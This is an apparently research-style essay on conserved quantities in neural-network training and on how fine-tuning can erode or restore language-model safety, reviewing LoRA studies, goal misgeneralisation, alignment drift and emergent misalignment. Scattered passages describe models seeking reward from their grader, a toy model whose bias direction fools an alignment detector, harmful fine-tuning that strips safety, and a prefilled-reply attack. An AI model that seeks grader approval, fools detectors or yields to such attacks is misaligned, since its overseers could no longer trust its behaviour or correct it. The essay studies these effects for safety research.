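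Xu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA*, found a similar advantage for small starts in two-layer linear networks where the old and new target matrices differ by a matrix of rank one. While the adapter is small, one direction, set by the pretrained weights and the new task, grows exponentially faster than the rest. The smaller A₀ is, the more this direction dominates by the time the adapter is large enough to affect the output. They proved that the loss reaches a level that falls as a power of the starting scale, while the time needed to reach it grows only logarithmically as that scale shrinks. In their tests on image classifiers, smaller starts also gave lower training error and, on some tasks, better test results.

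For language models, the most direct experiments replace the conserved value instead of tracking it. *Balanced LoRA* (Castin, Nadjahi and colleagues, 2026) showed that balanced factors speed up the end of training. For a rank-one adapter that fits its target exactly and whose factors have lengths a and b, the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero curvature is (a² + b²) divided by the smaller of a² and b². This ratio is 2 if both lengths are 1 and 17 if they are 2 and 0.5, although the lengths multiply to 1 in both cases. With the best learning rate, each step near the solution leaves at most about 11% of the remaining loss in the balanced case and 79% in the unbalanced case.

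Their method, BaLoRA, rebalances the factors after every training step without changing their product. They compared it with ordinary LoRA and with RefLoRA, an earlier method that also enforces balance. With each method, they fine-tuned the feedforward layers of the language model Qwen-2.5-3B using AdamW. On five datasets of instructions, dialogue and code, at rank 8, BaLoRA lowered the loss on held-out data by at most 0.002 (from 1.352 to 1.350 on one dataset). The differences were larger on a dataset of mathematics problems, for which the table gives the final training loss.

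| Method | Rank 8 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 1.035 | 1.030 |
| RefLoRA | 1.027 | 1.032 |
| BaLoRA | 1.026 | 1.014 |

At rank 8, both balanced methods beat ordinary LoRA. At rank 128 only BaLoRA does, so balance alone cannot explain its lead there. One possible cause is that two balanced pairs of factors with the same product can still differ by a rotation, and Singh's experiments showed that Adam, unlike gradient descent, is sensitive to that rotation. Another is that Castin and colleagues chose each method's learning rate at rank 8 and reused it at the higher ranks. They compared the methods by their losses, so it is still unknown whether rebalancing also changes a language model's answers to questions unrelated to the fine-tuning data, as the two-input example suggests it could.

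## Could a conserved quantity protect or forbid a goal?

The imbalance a model starts with can influence which solution fine-tuning finds, but an architecture's conserved quantities almost never rule out any solutions. If they did, a developer might be able to prove in advance that fine-tuning could not give a model a harmful goal or remove a good one. A goal that the fine-tuning data do not test is somewhat better protected, but not reliably.

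### What a "goal" is in a trained network

A goal can mean a pattern in behaviour across many situations, which is how Brown and Young (2026) use the word in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small agents to find a particular object in a maze, such as a red diamond, then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, over 100 attempts per pair. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although training had never required them to choose between two such objects. One score per object was enough to predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

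A goal can also mean the internal mechanism behind such a pattern, such as a direction in the hidden responses that represents an outcome and influences the model's choices. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) makes a similar distinction between output-level and activation-level traits. Whether an answer flatters the user depends only on the prompt and the answer, whichever version of the model wrote it. An internal trait is harder to follow because training may move the concept to a different direction.

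### From weights to goals

The hopeful argument has three steps:

1. Gradient flow keeps certain functions of the weights constant.
2. A model's goals, in either sense, depend on its weights.
3. Fine-tuning therefore cannot reach some goals and cannot remove others.

The first two steps are true, at least under gradient flow, but the third does not follow. A conserved value protects a goal only if every weight setting that training can reach with that value has the goal, and forbids it only if none of them does.

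Suppose x measures how much an option helps the user, the two-weight network scores each option from its x, and a program picks the option with the highest score. At weights (2, 1) the score is 2x, so the program picks the most helpful option, while at (2, −1) the score is −2x, so it picks the most harmful one. The imbalance is 4 − 1 = 3 in both cases. As in the earlier reversal from 3 to −3, gradient flow takes the weights from (2, 1) to (2, −1), reversing the goal while the imbalance stays at 3 throughout, if the target for x = 1 changes to −2.

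The same is possible for any product c and any imbalance Q. The weights with both values satisfy

w₁² = ½(√(Q² + 4c²) + Q) and w₂² = ½(√(Q² + 4c²) − Q),

with signs chosen to match the sign of c. For example, a network with an imbalance of 3 can multiply its input by 1,000 if its weights are about 31.65 and 31.60. So the imbalance rules out no function.

This carries over to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Rescaling a unit by a changes its imbalance to

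a²·(‖w_in‖² + b²) − ‖w_out‖²/a².

If a unit has at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight, its imbalance takes every real value as the rescaling factor a grows from 0. Such units can therefore compute the same function with any combination of imbalances. The imbalance does not determine the mechanism either, because rescaling changes the size of a unit's responses but not which inputs it responds to.

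Even when such weights exist, training may not reach them. This can happen when output signs are frozen or when a two-weight network has an imbalance of exactly 0. At any other value, the imbalance affects only how long a reversal takes. The table shows how long gradient flow takes to lower the output for x = 1 from 2 to 0 when the target is −2. At a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is about 100 steps.

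| Imbalance | Time until the output reaches 0 |
|---|---|
| 15.75 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 2.1 |
| 0 | never |

A nearly balanced network therefore resists reversal for longer, but this is only a delay.

### Are conserved quantities "mostly boring"?

Lucius Bushnaq, a co-author of the 2024 work on sources of flatness in trained networks, has called these conserved quantities "mostly boring". In a neural network, a conserved quantity is in effect a coordinate along a flat direction, and models that differ only in this coordinate behave the same. Conserved quantities are much more informative in physics, where a ball of gas with high energy and angular momentum behaves very differently from one with little of either. Bushnaq accepts that the quantities can help with bookkeeping in calculations about learning, but expects them to reveal little about how a model works inside.

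Bushnaq reasons that a coordinate with zero gradient keeps its starting value, but this depends on the choice of coordinate. The ratio w₁/w₂ also labels positions on an orbit, yet it falls from 2 to 1.62 when the network trains from (2, 1) to an output of 3. The rotation in the 2×2 network has no conserved coordinate of its own. There are therefore fewer conserved quantities than Bushnaq's reasoning suggests, but this does not make the remaining ones more informative.

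One of several people who replied pointed out that the gradient varies along an orbit, which is why the starts (2, 1) and (4, 0.5) learned at different speeds. They had moved networks to the point on their orbits where the total gradient is smallest, which in the two-weight network is where Q = 0. Networks with more than 100 layers then trained without skip connections, although normalisation layers now seem to achieve much the same. This reply is correct, and Anguita and colleagues give further evidence that equal functions can learn differently. Bushnaq's argument holds for what a model does now, but not for what it will learn next. But the reply shows only that conserved quantities influence later learning, not that they forbid any goal.

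Another reply was that symmetries particular to one solution may be more interesting than those built into the architecture. A ReLU network with one input computes a line with kinks in it. If the slopes on both sides of a kink become equal, the kink disappears, and its position no longer affects the function. Take

f(x) = 2x + u·ReLU(x − k)

with u = 0, so that k can have any value. Now suppose fine-tuning changes only u, until the output for x = 4 rises from 8 to 11. If k is 1, u becomes 1 and the output for x = 2 rises from 4 to 5. If k is 3, u becomes 3 and the output for x = 2 stays at 4. The position of the invisible kink thus determines how far the new behaviour spreads to other inputs. Bushnaq doubted that such local quantities would be more interesting, and here the doubt seems mistaken. But if fine-tuning can also change k, then k starts to move as soon as u is no longer zero, so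 it offers no lasting protection.

A third suggestion involved a symmetry in how weights are randomly chosen before training. With the usual methods, a layer is just as likely to produce a given set of responses as a rotated version of that set. Theorists use this symmetry to simplify calculations about very wide networks. But it applies to a distribution over many networks, and a pretrained model is a single network that training has already moved away from that distribution. The person who suggested it hoped to find approximate versions that would apply to partly trained networks, but did not know how to derive conserved quantities from them.

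### Goals that fit the same data

The fine-tuning data are a more plausible source of protection. If two goals call for the same outputs on all of these data, they have the same loss, so the loss doesn't push the model from one to the other.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns to judge code from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model could learn either to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. The answers would differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

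In their formal version, a goal is a utility function, which assigns a score to each outcome. A training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions if the same policies, or rules for choosing actions, maximise both in every training situation. Friedl and colleagues consider training methods that might produce any agent that performs optimally in training. They prove that if the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, such a method might produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations, because that agent is also optimal in training.

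This result shows only what is possible. How likely each solution is depends on the weights that real training starts from and the solutions it favours. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, because every optimal agent then gives the answers the evaluator would approve, even when they are wrong.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that seeking reward for its own sake fits almost any training data. The researchers tested four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training, and later versions sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. The training data may not have left the goal entirely ambiguous, though, because following the grader earns extra reward wherever the grader is wrong.

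The direct remedy is to train in situations where the two goals require different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these distinguishing levels. Developers don't need to know them in advance to use its method, but some must be available before deployment, and the reward in them must be reliable.

### Why an untested goal resembles a conserved quantity

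In the earlier linear model, f(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, fine-tuning on only the input (1, 0) exactly conserves the output for (0, 1). If (0, 1) stands for a situation where two goals lead to different outputs, this fine-tuning also conserves which of the two goals the model has.

Brown and Young found something similar in their maze agents. They trained each agent on one object for 3 million steps and then, in most cases, on a second object for another 3 million. The agents still valued the colour and shape of the first object afterwards, even when the second object had neither.

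To predict such preferences, Brown and Young described each agent, a network with 4.8 million weights, by ten numbers. The numbers determine a value for each colour and shape, and an object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values. In a stage with a single object, training moves the ten numbers in one direction only, until that object's value reaches a fixed level. Nine independent combinations of the numbers therefore stay constant during the stage.

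The table shows some cases with the fixed level set to 2. In the last two rows, training on a diamond also raises the value of a cross by half as much, and vice versa.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then black cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, shapes partly confused | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
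| Red diamond, then black cross, shapes partly confused | 1 | 1.38 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

In the third row, red already has some value, so cross gains less than it otherwise would. The real agents showed the same effect. In the last row, the value of diamonds rises during a stage that contains no diamonds. Nine combinations are still constant, but the value of diamonds is no longer one of them. Brown and Young also observed this kind of confusion, and in some cases training on one feature lowered the value of another.

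The model was fitted only to agents with one training stage, but it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives tested. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, and all the agents had the same architecture.

### Why it is not conserved in a network with shared weights

The output for an untested input x′ changes during training on an input x at the rate

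df(x′)/dt = −g·(∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)),

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for x, and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. While g is not zero, the untested output stays constant only if the two gradients are perpendicular. In the linear model, the gradients for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the inputs themselves, so they are always perpendicular.

In the network f(x) = v·(b₁·x₁ + b₂·x₂), the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both use v, and the dot product of their output gradients with respect to the weights is b₁·b₂. Suppose the weights (v, b₁, b₂) start at (1, 0, 1) and fine-tuning trains the output for (1, 0) toward 2. The dot product is 0 at first, so the output for (0, 1) does not initially change. But b₁ grows to fit the target, and the gradients stop being perpendicular. Training ends at about (1.60, 1.25, 1), and the output for (0, 1) has risen from 1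 to 1.60. A check at the start of fine-tuning would have found no interference between the two inputs.

In subliminal learning, a student language model picks up a trait of a teacher model, such as a liking for some animal, by training on the teacher's outputs, even though these seem unrelated to the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), this requires the two models to start from the same weights. Whether data are irrelevant to a goal therefore depends on the model's weights as well as on what the data appear to be about.

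Reinforcement learning can also change a trait that the reward does not mention. Let s be the trait score of an answer, and ω the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of that answer. Soubki and colleagues show that the average level T of an output-level trait changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of the two. This is a case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If 40% of answers agree with the user and a step makes each of them 10% more likely, agreement rises by 4 percentage points, whatever the reason for the step. The trait stays constant only if it is uncorrelated with the changes in probability.

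The experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. With four options, copying a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing, so correct answers and agreement went together. Agreement spread even though the reward distinguished solving the problem from copying, which often failed.

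### Movement without any pull from the loss

Weight decay can change a model's behaviour even after it fits its data perfectly. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) trained the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on one example, the input (1, 1) with a target of 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit this example. Starting from weights (−1, 1), the model took about ten steps to reach (0, 2), where its output is 2x₂. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moved the weights to about (1, 1), where the output is x₁ + x₂. The training loss stayed close to zero, but the output for the input (1, 0) rose from 0 to 1. Without decay, w₁ − w₂ would have stayed at −2.

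Musat proved a general version for smooth networks with squared error and very weak weight decay. Close to a perfect fit, the gradient becomes perpendicular to the set of perfect fits, so only weight decay moves the model along this set, in the direction that shrinks the weights fastest. Over a long run, this process can replace one rule with another. In the short fine-tuning run considered earlier, decay would shrink a difference such as w₁ − w₂ by only about 0.1%.

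Noise can change a network's internal mechanism while its behaviour stays the same. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, studied small networks that kept training on new examples after they had finished learning. Their performance was stable, but their internal responses slowly rotated. The noise came from parts of the input that the networks had learned to ignore, and the rotation was faster when these parts varied more.

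In the two-layer linear networks, this rotation is the symmetry that has no conserved quantity of its own, so small movements away from the solutions and back can add up to a rotation. A detector that looks for a goal in one fixed direction could then stop working even though the model behaves as before.

### Would such movements add up to misalignment?

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and imperfect tests. The argument for it is that alignment, like a warm pot in a cold room, is an unusually specific state, so random changes tend to destroy it. Developers can counter this by selecting models that pass their tests, but too much selection against a fixed test favours models that exploit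 its flaws.

Clymer and colleagues also give the main objection. A misaligned model that passes every test is in a very specific state too, so it is unclear why drift would lead there. One answer is that many more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment, but nobody has tested this claim about weight space. A commenter added that damage to fine-tuning would more likely return a language model to its pretrained behaviour than give it a coherent new goal.

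Musat's result is another reason for doubt, because movement along a flat direction need not be random. Weight decay directs it towards smaller weights, no matter how many misaligned settings lie elsewhere. We cannot tell from the imbalance whether those smaller weights implement the better goal.

The evidence on drift is mixed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained without any rewards for honesty or harmlessness, mostly produced benign reasoning. In a small fine-tuning experiment by Clymer and colleagues, a 70-billion-weight Llama model hardly drifted, while misalignment in GPT-4o-mini rose and then fell. Clymer and colleagues guess that the hypothesis will prove either wrong or harmless, but they do not rule it out for more capable systems.

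One of their toy models has such a flat direction. A detector's reading is the model's alignment plus a bias, and training can change both. If alignment falls by 10 points and the bias rises by 10, the reading stays the same. In their simulation, random nudges and repeated corrections raised the bias until alignment had dropped to zero. Adding a small penalty on the bias made the direction no longer flat and prevented the collapse. Clymer and colleagues suggest that real models might naturally face such a penalty if fooling a detector meant distorting representations that the model also needs for other tasks.

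## What happens when language models are fine-tuned for or away from safety

Further training can erode the effects of safety fine-tuning. In 2023, Qi and colleagues made GPT-3.5 Turbo consistently unsafe by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples. Fine-tuning on harmless instruction data can also make a model refuse less often. Several explanations of this erosion rely on the geometry of weight space, but they use curvature and overlap between directions, not symmetry.

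### Why a random update should do little damage

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask why training a language model on mathematics problems often damages its safety. Safety seems to depend on few directions in weight space. In 2024, Wei and colleagues found that removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect. Training on mathematics problems should therefore miss the important directions almost entirely.

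To measure sensitivity, Springer and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix F. For each answer y to a prompt, let s be the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the weights. F is the average of s·sᵀ, so it records how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small change in each weight direction. The damage to a safety skill, such as refusing, is the average fall in the log probability of the ideal answers. If the model starts out giving those answers with exactly the right probabilities, a small weight change Δ causes damage of about

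½·ΔᵀFΔ.

A symmetry that preserves the network's function leaves every output probability unchanged, so its generator χ satisfies Fχ = 0. The sensitive directions of F are therefore perpendicular to every such generator, and moving the weights along a symmetry orbit cannot erode safety.

Suppose that d of n directions are sensitive and that fine-tuning moves the weights in a random direction. On average, a fraction d/n of the update's squared length lies in the sensitive directions. With 3 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that fraction is one in 3 million, and the damage is 3 million times smaller than if the whole update lay in sensitive directions.

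### How a path can bend into the sensitive directions

Real updates follow the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and this gradient changes as the weights move. Let g be the gradient at the start and H the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. After a short time t, gradient flow has moved the weights by

−t·g + ½t²·Hg + (terms of order t³).

Even if g has no component in the sensitive directions, Hg can have one. If it does, the path starts parallel to the safe directions and then bends away from them.

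The network f(x) = v·(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) from the previous section behaves this way when training starts at (v, b₁, b₂) = (1, 0, 1) and raises the output for (1, 0) towards 2. Let the output for (0, 1), which starts at 1, represent the safety skill. At first only b₁ changes, at a rate of 2, and the safety output does not depend on b₁. But gradient flow conserves v² − b₁² = 1, so v grows as √(1 + b₁²), which is about 1 + 2t² for small t. The squared-error loss on the safety skill, ½(v − 1)², therefore grows as 2t⁴.

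In this network, the conserved quantity fully explains why the training path bends. Training paths in other networks can bend without one, as they can in a GELU layer, which has no conserved quantity.

Springer and colleagues combine three requirements into what they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** a few directions, each with curvature of at least λ, account for nearly all of F.
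- **Initial orthogonality:** the fine-tuning gradient has a component of at most ε in these directions.
- **Curvature coupling:** the component of Hg in these directions, weighted by the square root of F, has a length of at least γ.

They prove that the movement into the sensitive directions, weighted in the same way, is at least about ½γt² minus a term proportional to εt and another of order t³. Since damage is proportional to the square of this movement, they conclude that it grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by 16, compared with 4 if the gradient had pointed into the sensitive directions from the start.

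### A gap in the fourth-power law

The theory assumes gradient flow, a smooth model, a short training time t and a starting model that is ideal for the safety skill, though an appendix weakens the last assumption. Springer and colleagues call the degradation "structurally inevitable" under these conditions, but their proof does not establish this. The formula for the damage has an error of order t³, which for small t is larger than the t⁴ damage the proof is meant to guarantee.

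A small counterexample shows that the gap matters. A model has two weights, starting at (2, 1), and two outputs. The product w₁·w₂ represents the safety skill, and B = ½(w₁² − w₂²) is the output for a new task. Fine-tuning trains B from 1.5 towards 3, and the loss for each output is squared error. All three conditions hold: the only sensitive direction is (1, 2), the starting gradient is exactly perpendicular to it, and γ is 9. Yet the gradient of B always points along (w₁, −w₂), which is the generator of the rescaling symmetry of w₁·w₂, so the safety output stays at exactly 2.

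The path bends towards (1, 2) because the weights stay on the hyperbola w₁·w₂ = 2, which bends the same way. Here, training the difference of the squares conserves the product, the reverse of the earlier example.

The three conditions don't account for the curvature of the model's outputs, which contributes to the damage at the same order as Hg and can cancel it. Exact cancellation is probably rare in a large model, so growth like t⁴ could still be typical when the initial overlap is negligible. But this would be an empirical pattern that the three conditions don't imply.

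### What the fine-tuning experiments measured

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
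| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected instructions | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

The selected instructions look harmless, but earlier researchers had picked them because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. The paper reports that every dataset made the models more harmful, but two of the LoRA scores for Llama were 1.10, slightly below the starting score of 1.11. The math problems did great damage to Qwen and almost none to Llama, so any explanation has to involve the model as well as the data.

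To check the first condition, the researchers computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed each to 4,096 numbers by a random projection, and found that a few eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrix dominated. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some concentration was guaranteed, and only the decline among those 100 is informative.

Springer and colleagues then computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ after the same projection, for each fine-tuned model. With full fine-tuning, the financial, medical and openly harmful datasets had clearly higher scores than the harmless ones, but the selected instructions did not stand out, although they did great damage. With LoRA, the score did not track harmfulness clearly. They suggest that noise from the projection could explain why the selected instructions did not stand out, and that LoRA adds new dominant directions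 to the weights, which would make the old Fisher matrix less relevant.

The projection could also account for some of the success. Projecting to 4,096 numbers preserves the dot product of two vectors only to within about 1/64 of the product of their lengths. If the cosine between the weight change and a typical safety gradient is below 1/64, the score mostly reflects the lengths of the two vectors. Datasets that moved the weights further would then score higher, regardless of direction. Comparing the score with the size of the update would distinguish between these explanations.

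The score also requires a finished fine-tune because it uses the actual weight change, though it can still flag a model before anyone tests its answers. It measures overlap rather than bending. The researchers did not compute Hg, which they judged would take too much computation, and they did not test whether damage grows as t⁴. Saving the model after each step and measuring the damage would test this directly.

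With 100 examples and the listed batch settings, full fine-tuning in these runs takes about 25 steps. If the optimiser was of the Adam type, each weight of the Qwen model could move by at most roughly 0.0025 at a learning rate of 0.0001. Conserved quantities such as imbalances have little opportunity to change in such a short run. Training on openly harmful data still raised the harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.98, so keeping imbalances nearly constant evidently does not protect safety.

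### A narrow safety basin

If a few directions are dangerous, a developer could try to prevent fine-tuning from moving the weights along them. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards, and called the difference the alignment direction. They found that a model could move much further along this direction before becoming unsafe than it could along a direction produced by harmful fine-tuning.

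| Model | Tolerated distance, alignment direction | Tolerated distance, harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The paper describes the safe region as a basin that is long in the alignment direction and narrow across it. Its method adds a term to the fine-tuning loss that penalizes the part of the update perpendicular to that direction.

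The main tests of AsFT used Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from an ordinary task. Averaged over four tasks, 35.5% of the model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe after standard fine-tuning, 14.5% with an earlier defence called Safe LoRA, and 6.9% with AsFT. Accuracy on the tasks was slightly higher with AsFT, at 65.6% against 63.1% for standard fine-tuning. On a news classification task without any harmful examples, standard fine-tuning left only 2.4% of answers unsafe, so most of these results concern contaminated data rather than the loss of safety from harmless data that Springer and colleagues set out to explain.

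The defence clearly works in these tests, but the explanation is less certain. Yang and colleagues point out that harmful updates are nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006. However, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with 7 billion dimensions, where independent random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.00001. Peng and colleagues found in 2024 that random directions are safe to move along for some distance. The space perpendicular to the alignment direction therefore contains a few dangerous directions and a great many harmless ones, which agrees with the first condition of Springer and colleagues.

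This also suggests a simpler explanation for why the penalty helps. If the alignment direction is one among billions, a penalty on everything perpendicular to it applies to almost the whole update and keeps the model close to its starting weights. In an ablation, penalising movement along the alignment direction instead did not reduce harmful answers, but that result is expected under either explanation. Testing a plain penalty on the length of the update, at the same strength, would show how much the alignment direction itself contributes.

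The penalty limits how far the weights move by changing the loss, not through a conserved quantity. How much it limits them depends on its strength.

### Does the safety structure survive?

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of weight space instead of erasing it. They took Llama-3 8B Instruct before and after fine-tuning and moved its weights by small amounts in two directions chosen using gradients. They measured the loss on 32 examples at each point of a 20 × 20 grid around each model, then compared the curvature of the two resulting loss surfaces. The "structural difference" between the surfaces was 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general instructions.

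In a second test, Bach and colleagues computed the loss of six models on individual examples before and after fine-tuning, then correlated the two sets of losses for each model. The correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.995 on harmful content and from −0.06 to 0.51 on general instructions.

This seems hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning pushes a model out of a sharp, fragile region. In the same paper, fine-tuning with LoRA on ordinary instructions also made the models much less safe:

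| Model | Unsafe answers before | After LoRA | After restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% |

The two findings are compatible, because a surface can keep its shape while its height changes. If the losses on three harmful answers fall from 8, 9 and 10 to 1, 2 and 3, the correlation between the old and new losses is 1, although all three answers have become far more likely. In Llama-3 8B Instruct, the average loss on harmful content fell from 8.54 to 8.09. If these are averages per token, an answer of ten tokens became about 90 times more likely. The structural difference uses the absolute value of a correlation, so a surface turned exactly upside down would also count as unchanged.

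The restoration step is more interesting evidence. Bach and colleagues divide the data into harmful examples, whose loss they want to raise, and useful ones, whose loss should stay put. They move the weights by

H⁻¹·∇L_harmful,

where H is the Hessian of the loss on the useful examples. Multiplying by its inverse makes the update large where the useful loss is flat and small where it is steep. In practice they approximate the inverse, restrict the update to the LoRA weights and limit its size.

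This recovered most of the lost safety while reducing other abilities only slightly. But under an attack that starts the model's reply with the first four words of a compliant answer, the restored Llama-3.1 model still gave harmful completions 63.0% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the original and 78.4% after LoRA. And because the method trains on harmful examples, it may teach the model new refusals instead of restoring the old ones. Applying it to a model that never had safety training would help distinguish these possibilities. If that model needed a much larger update to reach the same level of safety, some effect of the original safety training had probably survived in the others.

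### Bypassed mechanisms

Research on the internals of language models has made the survival hypothesis more specific, starting with a study of training towards safety rather than away from it. In 2024, Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The units that promoted toxic words remained almost unchanged. Small changes to other weights had moved the model's internal activations away from the region that switched those units on. Scaling up the incoming weights of a few of these units brought the toxicity back.

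Later studies complicated this account but did not overturn it. Jain and colleagues found in the same year that safety fine-tuning changes feedforward weights only slightly, and that the change moves unsafe requests into directions that the original weights map to zero. Yushi Yang and colleagues found that lower activation of toxic units accounts for only part of the drop in toxicity, with the rest spread over many other units. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing a single direction from the internal activations of chat models largely stopped them from refusing.

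A data-dependent flat direction is a better explanation for why the toxic units persist than a conserved imbalance, which GPT-2's feedforward units don't have because they use GELU. Training does not change the outgoing weights of a unit that outputs zero on every training example. A GELU unit seldom outputs exactly zero, but when its output is close to zero, so is the gradient for its outgoing weights. Safety training that keeps a unit's output near zero therefore barely changes its outgoing weights.

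This kind of persistence preserves unwanted mechanisms during safety fine-tuning, but it could also preserve refusal mechanisms while a developer fine-tunes on something else. In both cases, it ends as soon as new data activate the unit again.

### Which of these measurements depend on the scale of the weights?

Several of these accounts use distances, angles or curvature in weight space. As with sharpness, rescaling the weights can change these measurements without changing any output. The comparison below is an inference from the symmetries described earlier, not a finding of the three papers.

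Suppose the two-weight network starts at (2, 1), and two fine-tuning runs change its weights by (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1). These changes are perpendicular. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ in all three networks preserves the function each one computes, but the changes become (0.2, 0.05) and (0.2, −0.05), and their cosine rises to 0.88. The rescaling also affects how far a weight can move before the output changes by a given amount. At (2, 1), lowering w₂ by 0.5 halves the output, while at (4, 0.5) lowering it by 0.25 is enough.

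| Measurement | Source | Can rescaling change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful answers; loss on each example | All three papers | No |
| ΔᵀFΔ with the full Fisher matrix | Springer and colleagues | No, if both models are rescaled alike |
| Overlap score after random projection | Springer and colleagues | Yes, through its noise |
| Initial orthogonality (ε) and curvature coupling (γ) | Springer and colleagues | Yes |
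| Cosines and tolerated distances | Yang and colleagues | Yes |
| Structural difference between loss surfaces | Bach and colleagues | Yes |

So the larger ratio for Gemma does not show that its safe region is narrower than Llama's in any sense relevant to behaviour. This objection does not apply to the loss correlations of Bach and colleagues, but the objection about height does.

A measure that depends on scale can be useful, because gradient descent depends on scale too. The three versions of x₁ + x₂ in the previous section on fine-tuning computed the same function with different weights. The dot product between their output gradients for (1, 0) and (0, 1) was 0.25, 1 and 4, and the larger it was, the further training on the first input moved the output for the second. A measure that is invariant to rescaling could not have predicted this difference. Measures should therefore be invariant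 when they are used to check whether a safety mechanism still exists, but not when they are used to predict what further training will do.

An experiment could test directly whether conserved quantities affect how much safety a model loses during fine-tuning. It would start with a safe model that has SwiGLU layers and make a copy in which some rows of the linear matrix C are multiplied by a constant and the matching columns of A are divided by the same constant. The copy would give the same answers as the original, apart from rounding, but its imbalances would differ. Both models would then be fine-tuned on the same harmless data to compare how much safety each loses. Springer and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Bach and colleagues do not report tracking an imbalance or any other symmetry invariant during fine-tuning, so their results leave open whether these quantities affect the erosion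 of safety.

### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning sometimes does more than weaken refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws and found that the model sometimes endorsed harming or dominating people when asked about unrelated matters, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In follow-up work, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in much smaller models. The bad medical and financial advice in the experiments of Springer and colleagues comes from that work.

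Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained a model on bad medical advice and found that they could confine the bad advice to medicine only by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned a general solution that changed those answers too. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one for a weight change of the same size, and random changes to the weights harmed it less. When the researchers removed the penalty and trained the narrow solution further, it moved towards the general one.

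A small model can reproduce the difference in size. Suppose one hidden unit responds with 3 to every request for advice, and another with 1 to medical requests only. Their outgoing weights, g and m, start at zero and are the only weights that train. The output measures how bad the advice is:

- for medical requests, 3g + m;
- for other requests, 3g.

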